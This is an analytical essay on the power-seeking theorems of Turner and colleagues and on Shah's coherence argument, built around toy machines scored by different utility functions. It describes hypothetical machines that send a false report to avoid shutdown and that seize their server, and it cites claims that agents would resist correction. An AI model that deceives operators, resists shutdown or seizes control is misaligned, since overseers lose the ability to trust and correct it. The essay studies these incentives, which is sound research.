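Shah's function reproduces a policy that someone has already specified for every situation. A rule only forbids some acts and leaves the agent free to choose among the others, so there are several ways to write it as a utility function. These functions can lead to the same behavior in ordinary cases but very different behavior when the agent's own survival is at stake.

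Suppose a machine has a rule that it can keep or break once a day, such as a rule against sending a false report. Its operators will switch it off after day 2. If it sends a false report on day 1, they will be misled and let it run to day 10. After day 1 it will have no further reason to break the rule. Here are three ways to score its conduct:

- The *day counter* gets one point for each day on which it runs and keeps the rule.
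- The *perfect-record machine* gets 1 if it keeps the rule throughout its history, and 0 otherwise.
- The *present-act machine* gets 1 if what it does now keeps the rule, and 0 otherwise. It asks the question afresh each day.

The day counter scores 2 if it complies. If it sends the false report, it loses the point for day 1 but gains the points for days 2 to 10, for a total of 9. So it lies to survive, although its function rewards only compliance. The perfect-record machine scores 1 for complying and 0 for lying, so it complies, as does the present-act machine.

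The machines that complied differ in another case. The machine will run for two days whatever it does. There is a 30% chance that an intruder will alter it overnight so that it breaks the rule on day 2. On day 1, without breaking any rule, it could take control of the server it runs on and reduce that chance to 5%. Taking control raises the perfect-record machine's chance of a fully compliant history from 70% to 95%, so it does so. The present-act machine gets a utility of 1 either way, so it is indifferent.

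| Machine | Comply, off after day 2 | Lie on day 1, run to day 10 | Leave the server alone | Take control of the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day counter | 2 | 9 | 1.7 | 1.95 |
| Perfect-record machine | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Present-act machine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Like the day counter, Shah's U gives a point per step. A commenter who co-wrote the reward-modeling paper argued that the agent should get 0 on every step after it departs from the policy, since otherwise it might depart in order to collect more points later. The paper's function avoids this problem because it depends on the whole history so far, and a history that has left H stays outside it. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed an infinite horizon, where no act can end the sequence of steps and either construction works.

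In the example, this assumption means scoring the days when the machine is off. If an idle machine counts as following the rule, complying earns 10 points by day 10 and lying earns 9, so the day counter complies. Whether it resists shutdown therefore depends on how its utility function scores a machine that is off, which the rule against false reports doesn't specify.

The co-author's correction creates a problem of its own. If the machine sends a false report by mistake, and its utility function gives 0 to every later step, it no longer has any reason to keep the rule. A function that keeps rewarding each compliant act avoids this problem. This difference has no effect if the agent always follows its policy, but a trained system makes mistakes.

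Another reader wrote to Shah that the twitching robot could be dangerous if it were trying to maximize the probability that it will twitch in the future, since a broken robot can't twitch and it might seek resources to prevent a breakdown. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent that wanted as much twitching as possible would be a threat, but his robot wasn't trying to do that. He imagined a random number generator connected to motors, which would make no effort to stay in working order. If it broke down, we could say that its utility function had assigned 1 to breaking at that moment.

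Shah's answer is correct, but it also shows that the function gives us little information, because we can assign a 1 to the breakdown only after we know that the robot broke. The reader was thinking of a function fixed in advance, which the robot uses to choose its movements. A robot with such a function would promote twitching, so it would have the usual reasons to protect itself.

A third participant proposed a fixed function that still makes the robot twitch at every opportunity. A twitch at step *t* is worth 1/3^*t*, so all later twitches together are worth half as much as the present one, and the robot would never skip a twitch to get more later. This resembles the scoring in which each of Ruth's lies counted a tenth as much as one told the day before. If each day counts a third as much as the day before, the day counter gets about 1.33 for complying and just under 0.5 for lying. In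 this example, it lies only if each day counts for more than about 62% of the day before.

Discounting doesn't remove the incentive to take control of the server, because doing so doesn't require giving up any utility now. The twitching robot has no such opportunity, since it has to twitch at every step and presumably can't do anything else at the same time. The reader pointed out that if a real robot's connection to its motors broke, it would be unable to twitch and might do whatever would let it resume. The participant who had proposed the function replied that in the standard formal models every action is always available, and that for any other model one could write a function that makes the robot twitch whenever it can. The reader answered that real agents, unlike those in the models, can be interfered with.

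The 30% chance in the server example is interference of this kind. We can remove its effect by not counting acts after the intruder's changes as the machine's own. The perfect-record machine then gets 1 whether or not it takes control, so it is also indifferent. As with Ruth, the result depends on which future acts count as the agent's own, which the function's author has to decide.

Even without that change, the perfect-record machine needn't seek power. If it can switch itself off at the end of day 1, doing so guarantees a clean record and scores 1, compared with 0.95 for taking control. A rule requiring a truthful report every day would remove this option, because a machine that is off sends no reports.

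The rule against false reports permits the machine to take control of the server or leave it alone. Only the present-act machine treats both as permitted and also refuses to lie on day 1. The day counter breaks the rule to survive. The perfect-record machine never breaks it, but treats taking control as better than leaving the server alone. So the one function that matches the rule exactly gives the machine no reason to take control, unlike the other two.

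The present-act machine has the drawback that its utility function changes every day, like the time-relative rankings in ethics. Ngo set aside such changes for very capable AI, arguing that an agent able to carry out its utility function will value preserving it. But that argument holds only if the function gives weight to the future. On day 1, the present-act machine gives no weight to what it does on day 2, so it has no reason to protect its rule from the intruder.

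The machine's indifference also does little to protect other people. Suppose it has a second goal of earning money for its owner, which it pursues only by permitted means. If controlling the server would help, it will take control, and the rule against false reports won't stop it. We could predict this from the money goal alone, without writing the rule as a utility function.

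## Power-seeking theorems over states and over histories, 2019 to 2022

Shah showed that any behavior fits some utility function over histories, but some behaviors may fit far more functions than others do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that majorities of this kind exist in a wide range of environments when the functions rate states. Shah was a coauthor, and the paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. In August 2021 the lead author, Alexander Turner, found that the majority can disappear when the functions rate histories instead.

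### A model in which only states matter

The theorems use a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. The reward depends only on the state. A reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

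Turner and colleagues represent each policy by its discounted number of visits to each state. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the state's reward times its discounted visits. Two policies with the same discounted visits to every state therefore have the same value under every reward function over states, even if they take different actions.

The machine with the override button fits this model if we use six states: one in which the shutdown order is in force, one in which the machine has control after an override, and the four end states "off", A, B and C, which it can't leave. The only way to express a rule against pressing override is to choose rewards that make "off" better than whatever follows an override.

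### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single reward function *R*, the best an agent can do from state *s* is the value of an optimal policy, *V**(*s*, γ). To cover a range of goals, they average over a probability distribution of reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't affect that reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the inverse, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the weighted total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

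Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The toy machine's average reward is 1/2 per step when it is off. When it has control, it can pick the best of A, B and C, and the highest of three draws averages 3/4. Pressing override therefore leads to more power than complying. In the paper's own example, the permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state with two places to rest has 2/3. A room with two states, only one of which lets the agent stay put, has a power between 7/12 and 2/3, depending on γ.

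Power is an average of optimal values, but optimal agents do not seek power by definition. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. With uniformly random rewards, the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions, although it yields high value for the others. The theorems therefore have to establish separately whether an action gains power and whether it is usually optimal.

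Power also depends on the distribution over reward functions. If we are certain that the machine is rewarded only for being off, "off" has the greatest possible power and having control has none. Turner and colleagues needed a way to say that "off" has less power without relying on a convenient choice of distribution.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Their solution is to compare each reward function with its rearrangements. The orbit of a function contains every function made by reassigning its values among the states. Suppose a function gives the machine's four end states these values: 10 to "off", 5 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values, 6 give the 10 to "off" and 18 give it to A, B or C. If a function favors override when its best available outcome comes after an override, then three quarters of this orbit favors override.

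The same holds for any four different numbers, so we don't need to know what they are. We also don't need a uniform distribution, because the count is the same within every orbit. Turner and colleagues apply this idea to distributions as well as single functions. They compare it to a vote in which each member of the orbit votes for the option it makes better.

The word "most" has a technical meaning. An inequality holds for most functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy its reverse. Members that rate the two options equally don't count, and a tie is enough. So "most functions favor override" can be true of an orbit in which one member favors override, one favors compliance and the rest are indifferent. In the main results, a further clause rules out the reverse statement, provided that the larger set of options contains something extra.

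Predicting anything from these counts requires assuming that every member of an orbit should count equally. The paper points out in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

Chess programmers had found a similar regularity, known as the Beal effect. A chess program that assigns random values to positions beats copies of itself that look fewer moves ahead. The highest random value is more likely to lie on a branch with many positions, so the program tends to choose moves that give its pieces more freedom of movement, which is useful in chess.

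### The main theorem and its symmetry condition

Turner and colleagues first prove a result that holds for every discount rate, but it requires the paths after the two actions to match step by step. The toy machine doesn't meet this requirement, because complying takes it straight to "off", whereas overriding takes it through an intermediate state before A, B or C. Relabeling the states can't turn the shorter path into one of the longer ones.

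The main theorem avoids this problem by considering agents that maximize their average reward in the long run, the case in which γ = 1. Rewards along the way then become negligible, and only the cycle of states in which the agent ends up matters. Staying in one state forever is the simplest cycle. In an environment without chance events, the theorem compares two sets of reachable cycles, a larger set *D* and a smaller set *D*′, under two conditions:

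1. *D* contains a copy of *D*′. That is, we can exchange some states in pairs so that every cycle in *D*′ becomes a cycle in *D*.
2. Any other cycle that could be the best one for some reward function shares no states with *D* or *D*′.

If both hold, then for most reward functions an agent that maximizes its average reward ends up in *D* rather than *D*′.

For the toy machine, *D* consists of staying in A, B or C, and *D*′ of staying off. If a reward function makes "off" the best, exchanging the values of "off" and A gives a new function that makes A the best. Repeating the exchange recovers the original, so different functions yield different results, and at least as many functions favor override as favor compliance. The second condition ensures that the exchange doesn't improve some third option. Since we could also have exchanged "off" with B or C, each function that favors compliance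 has three counterparts that favor override.

The theorem needs the first condition, as a version of the example with chance shows. Suppose override leads to a coin toss between A and B, while complying leads to "off" for certain. Override still has more possible results, but no exchange of states turns a certainty into a coin toss, so the theorem doesn't apply. Of the three functions that give 1 to one result and 0 to the other two, two favor override. Of the three that give 1 to two results and 0 to the third, two favor compliance, because for them being off is worth 1 and the coin toss is worth only 1/2. The majorities in these two orbits favor different actions, so neither action is favored by most functions in the required sense.

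One corollary is that, for any single state in which an agent can remain, most reward functions lead it to end up somewhere else, as long as it can reach another such state. This applies both to shutdown and to each spot where a robot could stand idle, but it doesn't imply that the robot avoids passing through such a spot. Shutdown is special only because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that should end up elsewhere must avoid it entirely. In Pac-Man, if going left would get the player caught by a ghost, most reward functions over game states make it best not to go left, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

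Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents seldom observe their whole environment, and that the results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Tarsney notes that such theorems rest on substantial assumptions about the agent's situation.

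They also say that their results apply when we know exactly which reward function the agent will optimize, but this is true only in the sense that a known function has an orbit like any other.

### Coherent preferences

Turner's first extension in August 2021 concerned the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had argued that an agent whose choices are coherent acts as if it has a utility function. Turner proved that the theorem about most utility functions also applies to most coherent agents.

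Suppose an agent's preferences among lotteries over some list of outcomes satisfy the axioms, so some utility function *u* represents them. Let φ be a rearrangement of the outcomes, and suppose a new agent feels about each outcome *x* as the old one felt about φ(*x*). If φ sends A to "off", for example, the new agent feels about A as the old one felt about "off". The new agent prefers lottery *M* to lottery *L* exactly when the old one preferred φ(*M*) to φ(*L*), which is when φ(*M*) has the higher expected utility under *u*. But the expected utility of φ(*M*) under *u* equals the expected utility of *M* under the function that gives each outcome *x* the number *u*(φ(*x*)). That function therefore represents the new preferences, so they satisfy the axioms too.

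Each rearrangement of the preferences thus corresponds to a rearrangement of the function. The share of a function's orbit that favors override therefore equals the share of the corresponding preference orderings that do. The choice of zero point and unit doesn't matter because it doesn't affect which option is best.

Turner concluded that, where the theorems apply, coherence is evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open. If the toy machine picks its first act by tossing a coin, it presses override half the time. If it has coherent preferences over the four end states, and we have no reason to expect one to rank above another, the probability rises to 3/4. The strength of the evidence depends on how we would expect an incoherent machine to act, which the theorems don't cover. If we expected an incoherent machine never to press override unless told to, for example,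 coherence would be much stronger evidence.

This conclusion qualifies Shah's argument without contradicting it. Coherence can be evidence about behavior, but only after someone has decided what the outcomes are. Turner writes that coherence over histories that include the agent's acts "tells you nothing", which follows from his second result.

### Why the majority disappears over full histories

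Turner considers an agent that sees a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels and chooses one pixel to flip at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", meaning that its later choices no longer affect what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it keeps control of the image.

Suppose first that an outcome is an observation history, the full sequence of images. A dead agent can reach only one such history. A living agent chooses among 10,000 pixels at each of the 49 remaining steps, so it can reach 10,000^49, or 10^196, histories. Each function that assigns a higher value to dying has 10^196 counterparts, each made by swapping the value of the dead agent's history with that of one of the others. In every orbit, therefore, survival is at least as valuable as death under at least 10^196/(10^196 + 1) of the functions.

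Suppose instead that an outcome is an action-observation history, which records the agent's choices as well as the images. The dead agent still chooses a pixel at each step, although its choices have no effect, and each sequence of choices is a different history. There are 10^196 histories after either first move. We can pair them, one from each side, and swap the values within each pair. This turns every function that favors flipping pixel 1 into one that favors flipping pixel 2, and vice versa, so the two groups are equal in size. Turner compared the resulting behavior to random twitching, since for randomly chosen functions of this kind no first move is more likely than another.

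He concluded that convergence is strong for functions over observation histories, moderate for functions over states, and absent for functions over action-observation histories. He compared the first two using an image of 2 by 2 pixels, for which a surviving agent can bring about 4^49, or about 3 × 10^29, observation histories. He counted 16 possible final images, one for each way of coloring four pixels, which gives a bound of 16/17. However, only 8 of these are possible, because each step flips exactly one pixel, so the number of black pixels after a fixed number of steps is always even or always odd. The correct count lowers the bound to 8/9, and there are still far fewer final images than observation histories.

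Turner's claim about observation histories is correct for this environment, but it depends on what the agent observes. If a dead agent's screen still displayed the last pixel it had tried to flip, it would have as many observation histories as a living one, and the majority would disappear. Turner notes that we can turn any function over action-observation histories into one over observation histories by including the previous action in the next observation. Conversely, a living agent that looked at a blank screen would have only one observation history, the same as a dead one. So the result depends on whether the record distinguishes more courses of events after one act than after another, not on whether it contains actions or observations.

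A state can also be a whole history, as in Turner's example of a chatbot whose state consists of everything written so far. If the chatbot can always add another message, every state leads to equally many continuations, and most reward functions give it no reason to seek power first. Another participant in the discussion had in mind a particular goal, such as getting customers to pay, and argued that an optimal chatbot might well take over computers to achieve it. They can both be right, because Turner was counting reward functions and the other participant was considering one that someone would plausibly choose.

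### The override example, counted

The toy machine is small enough that we can count every case. Suppose we draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The probability that the machine presses override is then the share of outcomes it can reach by pressing override.

| What counts as an outcome | Outcomes after override | Outcomes after complying | Share of functions that favor override |
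|---|---|---|---|
| The end state | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| The full history, with every key pressed | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| The history without keys pressed after shutdown | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| What the machine observes, if it sees the result | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| What the machine observes, if A, B and C look the same to it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The even split in the second row depends on counting "complied, then pressed key 1" and "complied, then pressed key 3" as different outcomes, although the keys do nothing. Turner's result uses the same convention, since his agent still acts after it dies. A reasonable objection is that a machine that is off doesn't press keys. If the record stops at shutdown, the figure is 3/4 again, even though outcomes are still histories that include the override.

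The majority grows as the future gets longer. Suppose the machine presses one of three keys ten times after an override, and a history records each press. There are 3^10, or 59,049, histories after an override and one after complying, so 59,049 of every 59,050 functions favor override. Rating histories instead of states can therefore strengthen the tendency as well as eliminate it.

The question of who decides which record is the right one resembles a question critics put to Turner about the Pac-Man example, where the count depends on treating "game over" as one state. He replied that we can't imagine whatever states we like, because the agent's design fixes how it represents its situation. He rejected as false, for example, the suggestion that "game over" might include an astronomical number of variants. This is a good answer for an agent that a developer has built with a particular set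 of states and a reward function over them. It doesn't work for a function that a theorist writes down afterward to describe a rule, because the agent's design doesn't determine how finely that function distinguishes histories. The theorist then has to choose among the records in the table, as theorists did when Broome and Dreier asked how finely to describe Maurice's holidays.

### The rule-keeper's own function

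The functions so far have been random, but we know the rule the machine follows, so we can write down a function for it and see where that function falls in its orbit.

Over end states, the machine's function gives 1 to "off" and 0 to A, B and C. Its orbit has four members, one for each state that could get the 1. Three of them favor override, so the theorem is true of this orbit, but the machine complies because its own function is the fourth. The other three functions describe different goals rather than slight variations on the rule. Giving the 1 to A, for example, describes a machine whose only aim is to bring about A, which is a promotional goal.

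Over full histories, the function gives 1 to the three compliant histories and 0 to the others. Its orbit contains 20 functions, one for each way to choose which three of the six histories get a 1. One of these is the machine's own function. Another gives 1 to all three override histories, so it strictly favors override. Each of the remaining 18 gives 1 to at least one history following each first act, so the two first acts are equally good.

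| Function over | Members of the orbit | Strictly favor override | Strictly favor compliance | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Full histories | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Breaking the ties favors neither first act. In 9 of the 18 tied functions, two of the three good histories follow an override, and in the other 9 only one does. A machine that picks at random among its best histories therefore presses override with probability 2/3 under the first group and 1/3 under the second. Including the two untied functions, 10 of the 20 favor override and 10 favor the other act. The function Shah builds from a complete policy has a single best history, so the first acts never tie, but its orbit also splits 30 to 30.

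Most of these 20 functions don't correspond to any rule a person would state. For example, one gives 1 to complying and pressing key 1, complying and pressing key 2, and overriding and pressing key 3. Reassigning the values among histories doesn't preserve the rule, because the procedure doesn't require histories that involve the same forbidden act to get the same value.

A theorem about utility functions has no bearing on a machine described only by a rule. Recasting the rule as a utility function brings the machine into the class the theorem covers, but doesn't put it in the majority. With end states, the majority favors override and the machine is in the minority. With full histories, there is no majority. But in the version with ten key presses and no record after shutdown, a function that gives 1 to complying and 0 to everything else has an orbit of 59,050 members. All of them favor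 override except the complying machine's own function. Thorstad later objected more generally that an agent maximizes its own values, not rearrangements of them.

The rest of the orbit would matter if we weren't sure that the machine had the rule. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an error in its construction gave it a random member of the orbit over end states. The probability that it presses override is then 10% of 3/4, or 7.5%. If the random member came from the orbit over full histories, the probability would be 5%. Both estimates come mainly from the 10%, which is a claim about how people build machines, not about utility functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that we have some information of this kind, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

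Turner drew bolder conclusions in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He writes that his theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with ours. He also predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction is about objectives and extrapolates from the theorems, while the claim about resisting correction is about an agent and follows only if we may treat that agent's goal as typical of possible objectives.

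### Agents that don't maximize

The remaining assumption is that the agent maximizes something. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces it with a weaker one. The paper covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function or the reward function used in training, and returns the probability of each result. The procedure is retargetable from one set of results to another if a rearrangement of the parameter always turns a preference for the first set into a preference for the second. If *n* different rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many parameters favor the second set as favor the first. This settled a conjecture from the earlier paper that, for example, if one set has 500 times as many options as another, at least 500 times as many reward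 functions favor it.

The simplest example is a Pac-Man game with three endings, in which the player meets a ghost and dies, eats a cherry, or eats an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, and a player that maximizes utility survives in four of them. A player that minimizes utility also survives in four. A player that chooses at random among all endings worth at least 3 survives for certain in two cases and half the time in the other four, so no assignment makes it favor the ghost. The tendency to survive arises because two endings are fruits and only one is the ghost, and it holds for most ways of choosing by utility.

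The method in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* works for outcomes of any type, such as states, trajectories or the receipt of an item. Changing the type of outcome can reverse the prediction, even when the environment and the decision-making method stay the same. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player can begin with any of five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose that the player will die unless it climbs down. If rewards attach to the first action itself, most reward functions make one of the four fatal actions the best. If rewards attach to later states, most make it best to climb down and live.

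Turner and Tadepalli also give an example of a procedure that isn't retargetable because it picks the same result whatever the parameter. A machine that treats its rule as a side constraint in Nozick's sense behaves this way with respect to the override. However we rearrange the goal it pursues within the constraint, the probability that it presses the override remains zero. It is still flexible about every task that doesn't require the override. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this machine when the parameter is its goal.

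Whether the parameter should be the machine's whole utility function, with the rule written into it, depends on what can actually vary. If changing the training reward could make the machine give up the rule as easily as it switches tasks, the rule belongs in the parameter, and rearranging it along with the goal gives the orbits we have already counted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because a method is useful when it can teach many different tasks. They compare an early algorithm that never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whatever the reward, with a later one that explores well enough to go after whichever items the reward favors. This is a good reason to expect flexibility about tasks, but it doesn't settle whether a rule that developers train into a system alongside its tasks would change when the tasks do.

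## Which limits on utility functions give predictions back, 2019 to 2026

We cannot predict anything about what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function over whole histories. Prediction requires limits on the function. Since 2019, researchers have discussed four such limits: rewarding only the current situation, rating only the final outcomes of a decision tree, treating money and other resources purely as means, and favoring functions with short descriptions.

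A good limit would exclude contrived functions, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever a twitching robot happens to do, but allow ordinary rules such as "never lie". A limit that excludes those rules can still yield predictions, but only about agents that follow no such rules.

### Rewarding only the current situation

In reinforcement learning, designers usually give an agent a Markov reward, a number that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many of them accept the "reward hypothesis", the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected total of such a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea by imagining that Alice has a task in mind and needs a reward that will get Bob, a learning agent that does whatever earns the most reward, to do it.

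A designer can state a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. Naming only a goal is often too vague. For example, in a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal" doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than never moving.

Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and Alice accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. For instance, a robot might go back and forth between two rooms and either report what it sees or stay silent in each, with Alice tolerating silence in one room but not in both. Suppose a reward makes her three acceptable policies equally good. Silence in room 1 must then earn as much as reporting there, since a robot that reports in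 room 2 may do either. The same is true of room 2, so silence in both rooms earns as much as the acceptable policies. The reward can't rule out only that combination because it depends on one act at a time.

Alice can get closer if she lets the acceptable policies differ in value. A small penalty for each silence makes silence in both rooms the worst policy, but it also makes reporting in both rooms better than reporting in one, a preference she never had.

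Abel and colleagues study only Markov rewards because several disciplines treat reward as the immediate worth of a situation, rewards over histories are hard to learn since the number of histories grows so quickly with their length, and Markov rewards are standard in the field. Engineers can also use the paper's algorithms, which quickly find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) examines three further classes of task: those with several objectives, those in which risk matters, and those that concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Both papers are about how to specify a task. None of the reasons for using Markov rewards suggests that an agent's own goals must have this form, so limiting goals to Markov rewards excludes some of them by assumption.

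If rewards can depend on acts, a designer can express the rule "never lie" by penalizing each lie. But *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* showed that every policy is optimal under some reward of this kind, so this limit excludes no policy. Letting rewards depend only on states excludes many contrived functions, but it also excludes the rule unless the state includes a record of past lies. Without that record, a truthful report and a false one that leave the world in the same condition would have to earn the same reward.

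One reader of Shah's essay proposed an intermediate limit: he expected AI systems to have utility functions over states of the world, and would let utility also depend on time if it did so proportionally. An agent that prefers an hour in one state to an hour in another would then also have to prefer ten hours in the first to ten hours in the second. This limit rules out Ngo's traveler if the traveler pays to circle among three cities because it values a different city at each step. Shah answered that such a limit comes from an intuition about AI and not from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which applies to any set of outcomes. He also doubted that rating states would be enough unless the states included only features that humans care about.

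A fixed penalty for each lie satisfies the proportional limit. With a penalty of 1 per false report, the machine that can send a false report on day 1 to avoid being switched off after day 2 will comply, because complying carries no penalty. But if an intruder might make it lie on day 2, it will take control of its server to reduce the expected number of lies from 0.3 to 0.05. Ruth, with the same penalty, would lie on Monday to prevent five lies of her own later in the week. So the limit allows the goal of minimizing one's own lies but excludes the stricter rule against lying now.

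### Rating the final outcomes of a decision tree

Tarsney lets an agent have any utility function over the final outcomes of a decision tree. He limits what we may assume about the function when we don't know the agent's goals. We draw it from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

1. Swapping utilities among outcomes doesn't change how likely a function is.
2. Every region of possible functions has some probability.
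3. Functions that rate all outcomes equally have probability zero, since an agent with such a function has, in effect, no goals.

He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for an agent choosing between two positions in a tree, one ranked above the other. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each definition requires the result to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

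On this account, power is the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. One position clearly gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that this kind of power is strictly convergent, because extra lotteries never hurt and sometimes help. It becomes absolutely convergent if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might if extra money raised the agent's chance of success at anything it tried. The agent can then shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever it wants.

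The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make it useful by definition. Tarsney replies that even his own simple results cover important cases such as survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available. He suggests that if the agent survives, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, so survival adds options without removing any.

That last step depends on what an outcome records. If the toy machine has to press override to survive, and outcomes include its acts, then surviving and doing nothing is a different outcome from complying. By surviving, the machine loses the history in which it obeyed the order, which was the best option for a machine with a rule against override. Tarsney acknowledges that his argument about survival idealizes a little. Drawing the tree so that different paths lead to the same ending is reasonable for an agent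 that wants paperclips, but if the agent has a rule about the path, that drawing leaves out the rule.

We can instead give every path its own ending, but then one position will rarely offer everything another does. For such cases, Tarsney has a broader comparison, in which one position has at least as much power as another if we can relabel the outcomes so that its lotteries include all of the other's. In the toy machine's tree of end states, relabeling "off" as A makes override the more powerful choice. If each of the six full histories is a separate ending, each first act leads to three of them. Relabeling then makes the two sets identical, and a random machine is as likely to comply as to override.

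The broader comparison is only weakly convergent. In one of his examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with chances of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 in the up lottery gives the first down lottery, so going down offers a relabeled copy of the up lottery and one more option. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, an agent with the opposite preference goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely.

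A better definition of power would still not rank every pair of positions. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two positions. In the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome and get an equal chance of each of the others. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the expected utilities when there are four outcomes.

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Favor one outcome |
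|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent mainly needs protection against the bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent needs a better chance at the good one. His three conditions allow distributions in which nearly all agents are of one type, so predicting which position a random agent prefers requires knowing more about how agents get their goals.

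Predictions are firmer for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer would rank any other position higher. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough. For example, if outcomes include the agent's acts, an agent that has seized power can't bring about a history in which it never seized any.

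Tarsney also considers agents with "non-consequentialist" preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He thinks that if such agents are possible, no goal is absolutely convergent. Weak and strict convergence might still hold, because someone ignorant of an agent's goals has no reason to think an aversion to power-seeking more likely than an attraction to it. That assumption is fair when we know nothing about the agent, but it gives us no reason to doubt a rule that we know an agent has. Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

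Gallow is more skeptical, concluding that we can't show that agents will seek power in any problematic sense without more substantive assumptions about them. According to Thorstad, he shows that three constraints on what we may assume about an agent's desires leave few convergent goals. Superintelligent agents may lean toward keeping options open, but disempowering humans could close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also want to keep an option without wanting to make it as secure as possible.

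### Treating resources as means

Yudkowsky's examples of incoherence involve people who waste pennies and fruit. In an online exchange about *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a reviewer emphasized this waste to defend the essay against Shah. The reviewer argued that we can describe any system as maximizing expected utility only if we use a trivial notion of resources and outcomes. With a sensible notion, the theorems yield testable predictions even about a bacterium swimming in search of food. Its energy is limited, so we can predict how an efficient bacterium would swim and check the prediction.

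Shah agreed, assuming that we know what the resources are, that the agent doesn't care how it uses them, and that it cares about other things the resources can affect. He thought these assumptions were often easy to make about a particular system, but he objected to arguments that assume only that a system is intelligent. The reviewer added that the description is less trivial if we know what a system would do in situations it never meets. Shah accepted this too, but asked how we could get that knowledge from such an abstract argument.

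This limit handles the twitching robot well, because the robot is wasting its battery if twitching doesn't count as something it wants. Rules are harder, because many of them, such as "never pay a bribe", are preferences about how to use resources. Ruth's refusal to lie for $100 looks wasteful if she cares only about money and what it buys. If she also cares about honesty, she gave up $100 for something she wanted. So whether her rule counts as waste depends on whether someone listed honesty among the things she wants.

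Including it doesn't protect every version of the rule. Suppose Ruth follows the strict rule against lying in the present. On Monday she would rather lie on Tuesday and get $100 than do neither, but on Tuesday she prefers neither. Someone offers on Monday to bind her to Tuesday's deal for $1, and on Tuesday offers to release her for another $1. If she accepts both offers, she loses $2 and gains nothing. If she foresees on Monday that she will pay for her release, she can avoid the loss without giving up her rule.

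In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley looked among the cited theorems for one showing that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and found none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve losses. Savage's theorem does the same and also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only a person's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

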